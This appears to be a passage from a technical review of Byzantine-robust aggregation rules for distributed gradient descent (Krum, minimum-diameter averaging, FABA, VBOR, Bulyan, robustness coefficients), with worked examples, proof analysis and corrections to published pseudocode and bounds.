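Krum never asks whether the vectors it prefers are close to one another as a group. Minimum-diameter averaging does, through the exhaustive subset search that Krum was meant to avoid. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, trace the method to a 1985 paper by the statistician Peter Rousseeuw and define it as follows:

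1. The server lists every subset of $n-f$ received vectors.
2. For each subset, it finds the diameter, the largest distance between any two members.
3. It outputs the average of the subset with the smallest diameter.

The example has six subsets of five numbers. The one without −3 has a diameter of 0.5, and the other five have diameters of 4.1 or 4.3. The server averages the five honest numbers and again gets 1.03.

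The method needs only $2f+1$ workers. The honest vectors form one of the candidate subsets, so the chosen subset's diameter is no larger than theirs. The chosen subset also contains at least one honest vector, because its size, $n-f$, is larger than $f$. The distance from that honest vector to any Byzantine vector in the subset is therefore at most the diameter of the honest vectors.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) calls the method "Brute" and estimates that one search would take more than five months with 57 workers, of whom 27 may be Byzantine. This estimate corresponds to examining about 14 quadrillion subsets at a billion per second.

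The search is practical with fewer workers. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis ran experiments with 20 workers and up to 8 Byzantine ones, which gives 125,970 subsets. Each subset contains 66 pairs, so the server does about 8 million lookups among the 190 distances it has already computed. Computing those distances takes far longer for a large model. It requires about 4.5 billion subtractions for a network with 23.5 million parameters, one of the sizes they used. The method is still impractical for large clusters with many suspected attackers.

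### FABA

Both Krum and minimum-diameter averaging compare vectors in pairs. FABA compares each vector only with the current mean:

1. The server computes the mean of the vectors it still has.
2. It deletes the vector farthest from that mean.
3. It repeats these two steps until it has made $\alpha n = f$ deletions, then outputs the mean of the remaining vectors.

In the example, the first mean is 0.36. The attacker's −3 is 3.36 away from it, and the farthest honest number, 1.3, is 0.94 away, so the server deletes −3 and outputs 1.03.

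The pseudocode that Xia and colleagues print deletes one vector fewer than their text and proof require when $\alpha n$ is a whole number. It sets a counter $k$ to 1 and deletes a vector only while $k < \alpha n$, so the loop stops after $\alpha n - 1$ deletions. With $f=1$ it deletes nothing, and the server returns the plain average of 0.36. *FABA* (Xia, Tao and colleagues, 2019), the conference paper that introduced the filter, prints the same loop, although its text says that the server keeps $(1-\alpha)n$ gradients.

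Starting the counter at 0 corrects the error. The mistake is easy to miss because the printed loop sometimes makes the right number of deletions. The 2019 experiments used 32 workers with $\alpha = 0.3$, so $\alpha n = 9.6$, and the loop would make nine deletions, which is the correct number. The pseudocode may also differ from the code that produced the results. In the later paper, FABA reached about 99% accuracy on handwritten digits with one Byzantine worker out of eight, where the printed loop would delete nothing and simply average the gradients. This suggests that the code did delete a vector, although plain averaging may also work under some of the attacks tested, such as one worker training on random labels.

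The server must recompute the mean after each deletion. Take the seven numbers from the earlier example, five honest ones between 0.8 and 1.2 and the attackers' −10 and −65. At first, the mean is −10, the same as one of the attackers' numbers. The server deletes −65, and the mean of the other six rises to −0.83. Now −10 is 9.2 away from the mean and no honest number is more than about 2 away, so the server deletes −10 and outputs 1.0.

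### VBOR

FABA may need many rounds when there are many Byzantine workers. Xia and colleagues therefore also propose VBOR (Variance Based Outlier Removal), which uses only one round:

1. The server computes the mean $\bar v$ of all received vectors.
2. It computes their standard deviation, here written $\tau$. For vectors, this is the root of the average squared distance from the mean, $\tau = \sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i \|v_i-\bar v\|^2}$.
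3. It keeps every vector within distance $\tau$ of the mean and outputs the average of those.

The server does not need the value of $f$. In the six-number example, $\tau$ is 1.51. The attacker's −3 is 3.36 from the mean and every honest number is within 0.95 of it, so VBOR discards only the −3 and also outputs 1.03.

Attackers influence both the mean and the standard deviation, so it is worth calculating when the test catches them. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers collude and all send the same vector, at a distance $D$ from the honest average. Let $D$ be so large that the honest vectors' differences from one another hardly matter. The mean of all vectors is then $\alpha D$ from the honest workers and $(1-\alpha)D$ from the colluders. The variance is

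$$\tau^2 = (1-\alpha)(\alpha D)^2 + \alpha\big((1-\alpha)D\big)^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha)D^2 .$$

The server discards the colluders if $(1-\alpha)D > \tau$. Squaring both sides and dividing by $(1-\alpha)D^2$ gives $1-\alpha > \alpha$, so the server discards the colluders only if they are a minority. For example, if $D=10$, then $\tau = 4.9$ whether 40% or 60% of workers collude. At 40%, the colluders are 6 from the mean and the honest workers are 4 from it, so the server discards the colluders. At 60%, the colluders are 4 from the mean and the honest workers are 6 from it, so the server discards every honest vector. At 50%, all vectors are at distance $\tau$ from the mean and the server keeps them all.

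Including the honest spread gives a more precise condition. If $S$ is the root of the honest vectors' average squared distance from their own average, the variance gains a term $(1-\alpha)S^2$, and the server expels the colluders only if

$$D > \frac{S}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}} .$$

If 40% of workers collude, the filter discards their gradients only when their distance $D$ from the honest gradients is more than 2.2 times the honest spread. If 49% collude, $D$ must be more than 7 times the honest spread.

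The calculation assumes that the colluders send similar values, but they gain by spreading them out. In the seven-number example, one attacker's −65 raises the standard deviation to 22.8. The other attacker's −10 lies exactly at the mean, while the honest numbers are about 11 away. VBOR removes only −65 and outputs −0.83, which has the wrong sign, even though fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. The −65 has hidden the −10, and FABA recovered the honest average from the same seven numbers because it had a second round, which VBOR lacks.

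Xia and colleagues suggest multiplying the threshold by a constant $c$, and choosing a large $c$ when few workers are Byzantine so that the server discards fewer honest gradients. By the same calculation, a server with threshold $c\tau$ expels a distant group only if the group's share of workers, $\alpha$, is below $1/(1+c^2)$, which is 20% for $c=2$ and 10% for $c=3$. A lone attacker among six workers is 17% of the total, so at $c=3$ the server would keep its vector however extreme it was. Choosing $c$ therefore requires knowing roughly how many workers are Byzantine, which VBOR was supposed to make unnecessary.

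### Bulyan and the single large coordinate

Bulyan addresses a weakness that affects every filter described so far, but only when vectors have many coordinates. Because a distance adds up the differences in all coordinates, an attacker can put the entire difference into one coordinate and still be no farther from the honest gradients than they usually are from each other.

In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters and equal noise in every coordinate, honest gradients are about 2 away from $g$ when $b=25$, so the noise in each coordinate is about $2/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.02$. Suppose an attacker copies the honest average in every coordinate but one, and shifts that one by 1.9, which is 95 times the usual noise. This vector is about 2.76 from a typical honest gradient, whereas two honest gradients are typically 2.83 apart, so Krum would probably select the attacker's vector over all the honest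 ones.

In general, the attacker can shift one coordinate by about $\sqrt d$ times that coordinate's noise, where $d$ is the number of parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this can matter even when training provably converges, because a neural network's loss has many local minima and the attacker can steer training towards a bad one.

Bulyan adds a coordinate-by-coordinate step to an existing filter such as Krum. The version in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* works as follows:

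1. The server runs the existing filter on all received vectors and moves the vector it selects into a separate set. (If the filter outputs something other than a received vector, the server moves the received vector closest to that output.)
2. It repeats this on the vectors that remain until the separate set has $\theta = n-2f$ members.
3. For each coordinate on its own, it finds the median of the $\theta$ values and averages the $\theta-2f$ values closest to that median.

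With seven workers, one of them an attacker, Bulyan selects five vectors and, in each coordinate, averages the three values closest to the median. Suppose the attacker's vector is among the five, and the values in the coordinate it altered are 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 3.0. Their plain average is 1.41. Their median is 1.05, so Bulyan averages 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 and outputs 1.05.

The same reasoning holds for any number of attackers the rule allows. At most $f$ of the $\theta$ selected vectors are Byzantine, which leaves at least $\theta-f$ honest values in each coordinate. The server averages only $\theta-2f$ values, so it can include a Byzantine value only if some honest value lies at least as far from the median. An attacker can still shift each coordinate a little, but can no longer concentrate the whole shift in one coordinate.

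This protection requires at least $4f+3$ workers. With six workers, Bulyan therefore cannot tolerate any attackers, whereas Krum can tolerate one and minimum-diameter averaging two. With 50 workers, Bulyan can tolerate up to 11 attackers, Krum 23 and minimum-diameter averaging 24.

Papers use the name Bulyan for different procedures. *FedGraM* (2025) gives the original counts, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues select $n-2f-2$ vectors and average $n-4f-2$ values per coordinate. With seven workers and one attacker, this means selecting three vectors and taking the median of each coordinate. The smaller selection count suits Krum better because it leaves $2f+3$ vectors for the last round of selection, the minimum Krum requires. The original count leaves $2f+1$, which is enough for minimum-diameter averaging but too few for Krum. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed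 SGD* (2021) also uses the smaller counts, but describes each round as discarding the highest-scoring vector instead of selecting the lowest-scoring one.

### What the server must know, and how long it takes

The table lists each filter's requirements and its running time per training step, for $n$ workers and $d$ parameters. The times for minimum-diameter averaging and Bulyan are for a server that computes the pairwise distances once and reuses them.

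| Filter | Must know $f$ | Minimum workers | Server time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Yes | $2f+3$ | $O(n^2(d+\log n))$ |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | Yes | $2f+1$ | $O\big(n^2d + \binom{n}{f}n^2\big)$ |
| FABA | Yes | $2f+1$ | $O(fnd)$ |
| VBOR | No | $2f+1$ | $O(nd)$ |
| Bulyan with Krum | Yes | $4f+3$ | $O(n^2d+n^3)$ |

The server doesn't know $f$, so an operator has to guess an upper limit. Guessing too low can leave a Byzantine vector in the average, while guessing too high makes FABA and Multi-Krum (with $m=n-f$) discard more honest gradients. Xia and colleagues recommend starting FABA with a small $\alpha$ and increasing it if there seem to be more Byzantine workers, but they don't say how the server would recognise this. They also mention fixing $\alpha$ at one half, which would discard half of all gradients at every step.

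All of these times grow linearly with $d$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this essential because many standard outlier detection tools rely on principal component analysis and take time proportional to $d^2$ or worse, and $d^2$ is $10^{18}$ for a model with a billion parameters.

Xia and colleagues give FABA's running time as $O(n)$ in their introduction and as $O(n^2)$ later. Both can be right, because each deletion requires comparing up to $n$ vectors with the mean, and the number of deletions depends on the number of Byzantine workers. The time grows in proportion to $n$ if the number of Byzantine workers stays fixed as the cluster grows, and to $n^2$ if their fraction stays fixed.

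Xia and colleagues also timed complete training runs in 2020, using four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. They trained a small network, LeNet-5, on the MNIST handwritten digits with 32 workers, 9 of them Byzantine, and the larger ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 8 workers, 2 of them Byzantine. The ranges below cover three attacks, in which the Byzantine workers sent random noise, trained on random labels, or replaced one coordinate with a random value. The comparison also included the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all received vectors, which the server has to approximate iteratively.

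| Rule | MNIST, 32 workers | CIFAR-10, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|
| VBOR | 3,214–3,333 s | 5,165–6,036 s |
| FABA | 3,697–4,448 s | 5,189–6,080 s |
| Krum | 11,614–12,025 s | 5,763–6,663 s |
| Geometric median | 23,125–24,276 s | 9,893–11,864 s |

With 8 workers, FABA and VBOR took almost the same time, and FABA was slightly faster in the test with random labels. With 32 workers, Krum took about three times as long as FABA. These timings come from one set of programs on old hardware, and they include the time workers spent computing gradients.

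The number of calculations explains only part of that gap. For 32 vectors, Krum computes 496 pairwise distances per step. FABA computes 252 distances to a mean when it deletes nine vectors, and VBOR computes 32. If time depended only on the number of distances, Krum's extra time over VBOR would be about twice FABA's, but it was 7 to 20 times FABA's. Much of the difference probably comes from how Xia and colleagues programmed Krum, so the table is weak evidence that Krum is inherently slow at this scale.

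## When is a distance-based filter guaranteed to help?

A guarantee for a distance-based filter has to hold for every vector an attacker might send, and it could take three forms. A removal guarantee would mean that no Byzantine vector survives the filter. A distance guarantee means that every surviving vector, Byzantine or not, lies near the honest average. A convergence guarantee means that training reaches a model at which the true gradient $g$ is small.

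No filter can give a removal guarantee, because a Byzantine worker can send a vector that an honest worker could have sent. Training doesn't need one either, since a Byzantine vector very close to the honest average does almost no harm, as Xia and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore usually prove a distance guarantee and try to derive convergence from it. Deriving convergence requires a further assumption, because a distance guarantee bounds the error relative to the honest spread, whereas progress in training depends on the error relative to the length of $g$.

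### FABA's lemma

Let $h$ be the average of the honest gradients, and suppose that every honest gradient lies within $\varepsilon$ of $h$. Suppose also that a fraction $\alpha < 1/2$ of the workers is Byzantine and that FABA deletes at least as many vectors as there are Byzantine workers. Then every remaining vector lies within $\varepsilon/(1-2\alpha)$ of $h$.

To prove this, let $a$ be the average of the Byzantine vectors and $l$ its distance from $h$. The mean of all received vectors is $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha a$, which lies $\alpha l$ from $h$ and $(1-\alpha)l$ from $a$. Every honest vector is therefore within $\alpha l + \varepsilon$ of the mean. At least one Byzantine vector is at least $(1-\alpha)l$ from the mean, because vectors cannot all be closer to a point than their average is.

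If $l > \varepsilon/(1-2\alpha)$, then $(1-\alpha)l > \alpha l + \varepsilon$, so the farthest vector is Byzantine and FABA deletes it. If $l$ is smaller, FABA may delete an honest vector. But that vector was the farthest from the mean and still within $\alpha l + \varepsilon$ of it, so all the others are too. Their distance from $h$ is then at most

$$2\alpha l + \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{2\alpha\varepsilon}{1-2\alpha} + \varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\alpha}.$$

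The same argument applies in the remaining rounds as long as FABA has deleted only Byzantine vectors, with a smaller Byzantine fraction and so a smaller radius. Once FABA deletes an honest vector, all the remaining vectors are already inside the radius, and further deletions cannot move them out. If FABA finishes without deleting an honest vector, it has deleted all the Byzantine ones.

In the middle step, Xia and colleagues instead place the survivors within $l$ of $h$. This cannot be right, because $l = 0$ when the attackers' vectors average exactly to $h$, and every survivor would then have to equal $h$. The correct distance, $2\alpha l + \varepsilon$, leads to the same final radius, so the lemma holds as long as the filter makes the full number of deletions. The loop as printed can stop one deletion early, in which case a single Byzantine vector could survive at any distance.

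The bound on the server output's distance from $h$ is tighter than the bound for individual survivors. If there are $f$ Byzantine workers and FABA deletes $f$ vectors, it removes at most $f$ honest vectors and keeps at most $f$ Byzantine ones. The honest vectors' deviations from $h$ sum to zero, so removing up to $f$ of them changes the sum by at most $f\varepsilon$, and the surviving Byzantine vectors add at most $f\varepsilon/(1-2\alpha)$. Dividing by the $n-f$ survivors gives an error of at most $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-2\alpha)$.

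| Byzantine fraction $\alpha$ | Survivors lie within | Output lies within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | $1.33\,\varepsilon$ | $0.33\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.2 | $1.67\,\varepsilon$ | $0.67\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.25 | $2\,\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 0.4 | $5\,\varepsilon$ | $4\,\varepsilon$ |

Attackers can come very close to both limits. Suppose 16 honest workers send single numbers, eight of them −1 and eight of them 1, so $h = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Four attackers each send 1.66. The mean is 0.332, which is 1.332 from −1 and 1.328 from 1.66, so FABA deletes an honest −1. The mean then rises to 0.40, even farther from the remaining −1s. After four deletions, all of them honest −1s, FABA outputs 0.665.

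The plain average of all 20 numbers was 0.332, so the filter doubled the error on this input. But it limits the error these attackers can cause to 0.67, whereas they could make the error of a plain average arbitrarily large.

The lemma's usefulness depends on $\varepsilon$, which has to cover the most distant honest gradient. In the running example, $\sigma^2 = 100$, $\|g\| = 1$ and $b = 400$. If the noise is normal and spread evenly over 10,000 parameters, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.5, and with 20% Byzantine workers the output lies within about 0.33 of $h$. If the server can rely only on Pinelis's inequality with $M = 20$, $\varepsilon$ is about 4 and the output may be 2.7 from $h$, far enough to reverse the direction of training.

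Xia and colleagues also give a distance bound for VBOR, their one-round filter, but the proof has two faults. It assumes that every Byzantine vector lies within one standard deviation of the mean and so passes the filter. The lemma therefore does not cover the earlier example with seven workers, where −65 was filtered out but its effect on the mean and standard deviation let −10 through, at a distance of 11 from the honest average. The last step of the proof also drops a factor of $n$.

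### A fixed radius instead of a fixed number of deletions

FABA deletes $f$ vectors however close together they are. A filter could instead use a bound, computed in advance, on how far apart honest gradients can be, and delete only vectors that lie farther away than that. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) use such a filter in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*. Each worker learns by trial and error in its own copy of an environment, so a complete trial takes the place of a training example. They assume that the gradient from a single trial always lies within a distance $M$ of the true gradient.

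With probability at least $1-\delta$, no two honest gradients are then farther apart than twice the radius from Pinelis's inequality:

$$\mathcal{T} = 2M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2n/\delta)}{b}} .$$

The server uses $\mathcal{T}$ as follows:

1. It lists every vector that has more than half of the received vectors (itself included) within distance $\mathcal{T}$.
2. It computes the mean of the listed vectors and picks the listed vector nearest to that mean.
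3. It keeps every received vector within $\mathcal{T}$ of the one it picked, and averages them.
4. If fewer than $(1-\alpha)n$ vectors remain, it starts again with the larger threshold $2M$, which no two honest gradients can exceed.

If all workers are honest and the inequality holds, the server keeps every vector, whereas FABA and Krum always discard some when configured to tolerate attackers. However, the server must know $M$, and a threshold built from a worst-case inequality is wide. With 20 workers, $M = 20$, $b = 400$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold is about 8.1. In the running example, honest gradients are typically 0.71 apart and the reversed gradient $-g$ is 2 from $g$, so the filter would keep $-g$.

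The filter can drop an honest gradient and keep one more than $1.5\,\mathcal{T}$ from $g$, contrary to what Fan and colleagues claim. For example, suppose that $\mathcal{T} = 2$ and $g = 0$, and that six honest workers send −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, all within 1 of $g$ as the inequality guarantees. Four attackers send 3, 3, 1.25 and 3.25. Every number except 3.25 has more than five of the ten within distance 2, and the mean of those nine is exactly 1.25, so the server picks the attacker's 1.25 in step 2. It then drops the honest −1, which is 2.25 away from 1.25, and keeps 3.25, which is more than $1.5\,\mathcal{T} = 3$ from $g$. Nine numbers remain, so step 4 raises no alarm.

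The distance guarantee still holds, but with a larger constant. Every listed vector is within $\mathcal{T}$ of at least one honest vector, which is within $\mathcal{T}/2$ of $g$. The picked vector is therefore within $1.5\,\mathcal{T}$ of $g$, and the survivors are within $2.5\,\mathcal{T}$ of $g$.

Their convergence theorem may need larger constants for the same reason, but its form is instructive. After $T$ rounds, the expected squared length of the true gradient is at most

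$$\frac{C}{T\,b^{1/3}} + \frac{8M^2}{(1-\alpha)^2\,n\,b} + \frac{192\,\alpha^2 M^2 \log(2n/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)^2\,b},$$

where $C$ depends on the learning problem. The first term disappears with more rounds and the second with more workers. The third is the price of the Byzantine workers, and only larger batches reduce it. With four Byzantine workers out of 20, $b = 400$, $M = 20$ and the largest $\delta$ that the theorem allows, the third term is about 171. As a promise about a gradient of length 1, that is empty.

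Fan and colleagues also use the theorem to bound the number of trials each worker needs. Ignoring constants, the bound falls as $n$ grows, but only until $n$ reaches about $1/\alpha^2$. With 20% Byzantine workers, adding workers beyond about 25 hardly lowers it.

The filter did much better in simulation than the theorem guarantees. With three Byzantine workers out of ten, Fan and colleagues trained a simulated running robot about as well as with ten honest workers. The attackers sent random vectors, took random actions, or sent their gradients multiplied by −2.5.

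In a further test on this and two simpler tasks, attackers who knew the filter tried to send vectors just inside its limit, and learning suffered only slightly. It is unclear how severe this test was, because the paper describes the malicious vector as the attackers' average gradient plus a number. If the code adds that number to every coordinate, the shift is $\sqrt d$ times as long as intended, and the filter may have removed the malicious vectors.

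### Krum's condition

Blanchard and colleagues state their guarantee for Krum in terms of an average distance instead of a maximum. Write $s = \sigma/\sqrt b$ for the standard deviation of a worker's gradient. If $n > 2f+2$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\cdot s < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f)^2 = 2(n-f) + \frac{2f}{n-2f-2}\Big[(n-f-2) + f\,(n-f-1)\Big],$$

then, according to the theorem, Krum's expected output lies within $\eta s$ of $g$. It therefore has a component along $g$ of at least $\|g\| - \eta s$, so on average the step goes downhill. A second part of the theorem keeps the output's fluctuations in proportion to those of an honest gradient.

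For 20 workers, four of them Byzantine,

$$\eta^2 = 2\cdot 16 + \frac{2\cdot 4}{10}\,\big[14 + 4\cdot 15\big] = 91.2 .$$

The noise-to-signal ratio $s^2/\|g\|^2$ must then be below $1/91.2$, or about 0.011. In the running example, each worker would need a batch size above 9,120.

The proof compares the selected vector with the average of its honest neighbours. Of the $n-f-2$ neighbours that count towards its score, at least $n-2f-2$ are honest (at least 10 of 14 in the example).

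1. If the selected vector is honest, its expected squared distance from another honest vector is $2s^2$, so $2s^2$ also bounds its distance from their average.
2. If it is Byzantine, its score is no higher than any honest worker's. That honest worker's score contains distances to honest neighbours, which are under control, and to at most $f$ Byzantine neighbours.
3. Krum's neighbour count always leaves out at least one honest vector, and the distance to that vector bounds the distances to the Byzantine neighbours.
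4. Nobody knows in advance which vector Krum will select, so the proof adds up the bounds for all $n-f$ honest workers and all $f$ Byzantine ones.

Much of the 91.2 comes from loose bounds in the proof. Step 4 contributes 32 by adding the bound for an honest selection sixteen times, although Krum selects only one vector. Step 3 contributes another 48 by replacing the distance to one unknown honest vector with the sum of the distances to all fifteen. Even with no Byzantine workers, $\eta^2$ is $2n$, or 40 for 20 workers.

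The start of the proof also has a gap. It assumes that the average of the honest neighbours has expected value $g$ because each honest vector does. That would be true if the workers were chosen beforehand, but here the neighbours depend on where the vectors fall. If an attacker places a vector to one side of $g$, its neighbours come from that side, and their average is off-centre too. The conclusion still holds, because a different argument, given below, yields a smaller radius.

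The radii in Krum's and FABA's conditions both grow with the number of parameters, so Xia and colleagues' objection that this growth makes Krum's condition hard to meet also applies to FABA. Blanchard and colleagues write Krum's $s$ as $\sqrt d$ times a per-coordinate deviation, and FABA's $\varepsilon$ grows in the same way because it has to cover the distance over all coordinates. The filters differ in the multiplier. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, Krum's $\eta$ is about 9.5 and FABA's $1/(1-2\alpha)$ is 1.67, although FABA multiplies a maximum distance and Krum a typical one.

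The multiplier $\eta$ also grows with the number of workers $n$, like $\sqrt n$ if the number of Byzantine workers stays fixed and like $n$ if their fraction does. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, $\eta^2$ is about 1,303, so five times as many workers require batches fourteen times as large. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller multiplier would be enough.

### From a single step to convergence

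Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero under four conditions. The inequality $\eta s \le \|g\|\sin\varphi$ must hold, for some fixed angle $\varphi$ below 90 degrees, at every model that training might visit. The loss must be smooth, the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and the gradient must point roughly away from the origin once the parameters are large.

The condition is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. As the gradient approaches zero, so does the right-hand side of the condition, but $s$ normally stays above zero because individual examples still disagree at the best model. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a weaker reading, in which training reaches a region where $\|g\| \le \eta s$. In that region, attackers can use the noise to steer the server's choice. With $b = 400$ in the running example, the region includes every model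 whose gradient norm is below 4.8.

The convergence theorem for FABA follows the same argument, with $\varepsilon/(1-2\alpha)$ in place of $\eta s$. Xia and colleagues require $\varepsilon < C\|g\|$ for some constant $C < 1$. Their angle condition is stricter, because the sine of the angle is $\varepsilon/((1-2\alpha)\|g\|)$ and cannot exceed 1. If a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, $C$ has to be below one half. This condition fails near a minimum, as Krum's does, but the theorem does not state this limitation.

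*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* proves a convergence theorem under the weaker reading. It calls requirements like Krum's the variance-to-norm condition and requires it only at models where $\|g\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With step sizes $1/\sqrt t$, the best of the first $T$ models has an expected squared gradient of at most $\tau^2$ or a term of order $\log T/\sqrt T$, whichever is larger. The relaxation is necessary because the honest workers add random noise to their gradients to protect private data. This noise never vanishes, so no aggregation rule can meet the original condition at every model.

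The condition is sufficient for a good step but not necessary, so when it fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, but an attack may still not succeed. In the same paper's experiments, training reached reasonable accuracy even where the relaxed condition failed, and the paper suggests that known attacks may be weaker than the worst case.

The paper also gives a constant for minimum-diameter averaging, $8f^2/(n-f)^2$, which plays the role of $\eta^2$. For 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, it is 0.5, against Krum's 91.2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Krum because the bound for minimum-diameter averaging depends on the largest distance between any two honest vectors, and the factor of 8 comes from setting that distance to $\sqrt2\,s$, the typical distance between two honest vectors. Sixteen honest workers form 120 pairs, and the most distant pair will usually be farther apart than that,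 though not by much if the gradients form a thin shell.

### The robustness coefficient

All these conditions mix two questions, how far a rule's output can be from the honest average and whether that distance matters for training. Allouah and colleagues separated them. They call an aggregation rule $F$ robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

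$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. The set $S$ stands for the honest workers. Since the server doesn't know who they are, the inequality has to hold for every choice of $S$. If $\kappa = 4$, for example, the output is never farther from the honest average than twice the honest spread.

A rule that satisfies this with $\kappa = 4$ also satisfies it with $\kappa = 10$, so the definition alone does not rank rules. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the robustness coefficient as the smallest $\kappa$ that works, and they bound it from below and above. A single bad input is enough to prove a lower bound, whereas an upper bound needs an argument that covers all inputs.

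No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, as one such input shows. Suppose 16 of 20 workers send 0 and the other four send 1. The 16 zeros may be the honest vectors, in which case the honest variance is zero and the server has to output exactly 0. But the honest workers may instead be the four who sent 1 and 12 of those who sent 0. Their average is then 0.25 and their variance 0.1875, so the output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625. This is a third of the variance, which matches the bound of $4/12$ for $n=20$ and $f=4$.

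### Bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum

For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues prove an upper bound of

$$(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f},$$

which is 7.77 for 20 workers and four Byzantine ones. The argument is short. Let $V$ be the variance of the honest vectors. The average squared distance between honest vectors, counting each vector's zero distance to itself, is $2V$. Since Krum selects the lowest score, the selected vector's average squared distance to its $n-f$ nearest vectors (again including itself) is at most $2V$.

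That neighbourhood and the honest set each contain $n-f$ of the $n$ vectors, so they share at least $n-2f$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the selected vector to the honest average is at most the sum of their distances to any shared vector. Over the shared vectors, the mean squared distance is at most $2V$ to the selected vector and $V$ to the honest average, both multiplied by $(n-f)/(n-2f)$ because the mean is taken over fewer vectors. Adding the two root-mean-square distances gives the factor $\sqrt2+1$.

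This argument works for any vectors. It uses no probabilities, so it avoids the gap in the original proof. Krum's original neighbour count is one smaller than the count Bareilles and colleagues use, and with it the same steps give a bound of 8.48 instead of 7.77.

They show that Krum's coefficient is at least $(n-2)/(n-2f+2)$ for even $n$, or 1.29 in the example. Suppose nine workers send 1 and eleven send 0. Krum selects 0, the majority value. If four of the eleven are Byzantine, the honest average is 9/16, and its squared distance from Krum's output is 1.29 times the honest variance.

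For Multi-Krum, Blanchard and colleagues had sketched a guarantee only for repeated runs of Krum, and they left the version that scores the vectors once as an open problem. Bareilles and colleagues describe their bound as the first proof that this one-pass version is robust. When it averages $m$ vectors, its coefficient is at most

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left((\sqrt2+1)^2,\;\left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\right)^2\right).$$

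The inequality sign in their Theorem 1 is reversed by a misprint, which turns this upper bound into a lower bound. The text introduces the expression as an upper bound, and the proof ends with "at most". The printed inequality also fails when $f = 0$ and $m = n$, because Multi-Krum is then the plain average and has no error, but the inequality would require a coefficient of at least 1.

In the example, the bound equals Krum's up to $m = 9$ and then falls. It is 5.16 at $m = 14$, the setting of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, and 4.43 at $m = 16$, where the server drops only as many vectors as there may be attackers.

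For $m = n-f$ and $n > 3f$, the coefficient is also at least $4f/(n-2f)$, or 1.33 here. This bound comes from an input with four vectors at −1, twelve at 0 and four just below 1. Multi-Krum drops the four at −1 and outputs almost 0.25. If the dropped vectors were honest and the four near 1 were Byzantine, the correct output, the mean of the honest vectors, would be −0.25.

| 20 workers, 4 Byzantine | Coefficient at least | Coefficient at most |
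|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| Multi-Krum, $m = 16$ | 1.33 | 4.43 |

Multi-Krum has a smaller upper bound than Krum, but this doesn't prove that it is more robust, because its true coefficient could be 4 and Krum's 2. Adding workers doesn't resolve this, because Multi-Krum's upper bound is always above $n/(n-2f)$ and Krum's lower bound is always below it. With these formulas, the two ranges therefore overlap whenever there is a Byzantine worker.

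A small change to the proof separates them when attackers are few. With $m = n-f$, Bareilles and colleagues bound the error from the honest vectors that Multi-Krum keeps as if those vectors could all deviate in the same direction. But deviations from the honest average sum to zero, so the kept vectors' deviations exactly offset those of the honest vectors that Multi-Krum drops, and it drops at most $f$ of them. With the rest of the proof unchanged, the upper bound becomes

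$$\frac{f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{2(n-f)}+\sqrt f}{\sqrt{n-2f}}\right)^2 .$$

For four Byzantine workers out of 20, the new bound on Multi-Krum's coefficient is 2.58 instead of 4.43. For ten out of 100, it is 0.90, while the published formula gives 2.62. Krum's coefficient is at least 1.20 in that second case, so Multi-Krum is provably more robust there. The new bound also goes to zero as the Byzantine fraction does, as it should, because Multi-Krum approaches the plain average. Krum's coefficient cannot go to zero, because Krum returns one worker's vector, and the distance from a single honest vector to the average is typically as large as the spread of the honest vectors.

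### Why κ needs no condition on g, and what error remains

A robustness coefficient $\kappa$ bounds the error relative to the honest spread, without reference to $\|g\|$, so the bound holds whether the gradients are precise or almost pure noise. Krum's original theorem guarantees that the expected step is a descent direction, which no rule can guarantee without a bound on the noise relative to $g$. With $\kappa$, the noise has to be compared with $g$ only when analyzing training.

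The output always lies within $\sqrt{\kappa V}$ of the honest average. For iid data, the honest average has expected value $g$ and $V$ has expected value $s^2(1-1/(n-f))$, so the expected output is within $s\sqrt{\kappa(1-1/(n-f))}$ of $g$. If that radius is less than $\|g\|$, the expected output has a positive component along $g$. This condition has the same form as Krum's, with a much smaller constant.

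| 20 workers, 4 Byzantine | Constant | Noise-to-signal ratio must be below | Batch size needed if $\sigma^2 = 100$, $\lVert g\rVert = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, original theorem | 91.2 | 0.011 | 9,120 |
| Krum, from $\kappa \le 7.77$ | 7.29 | 0.14 | 729 |
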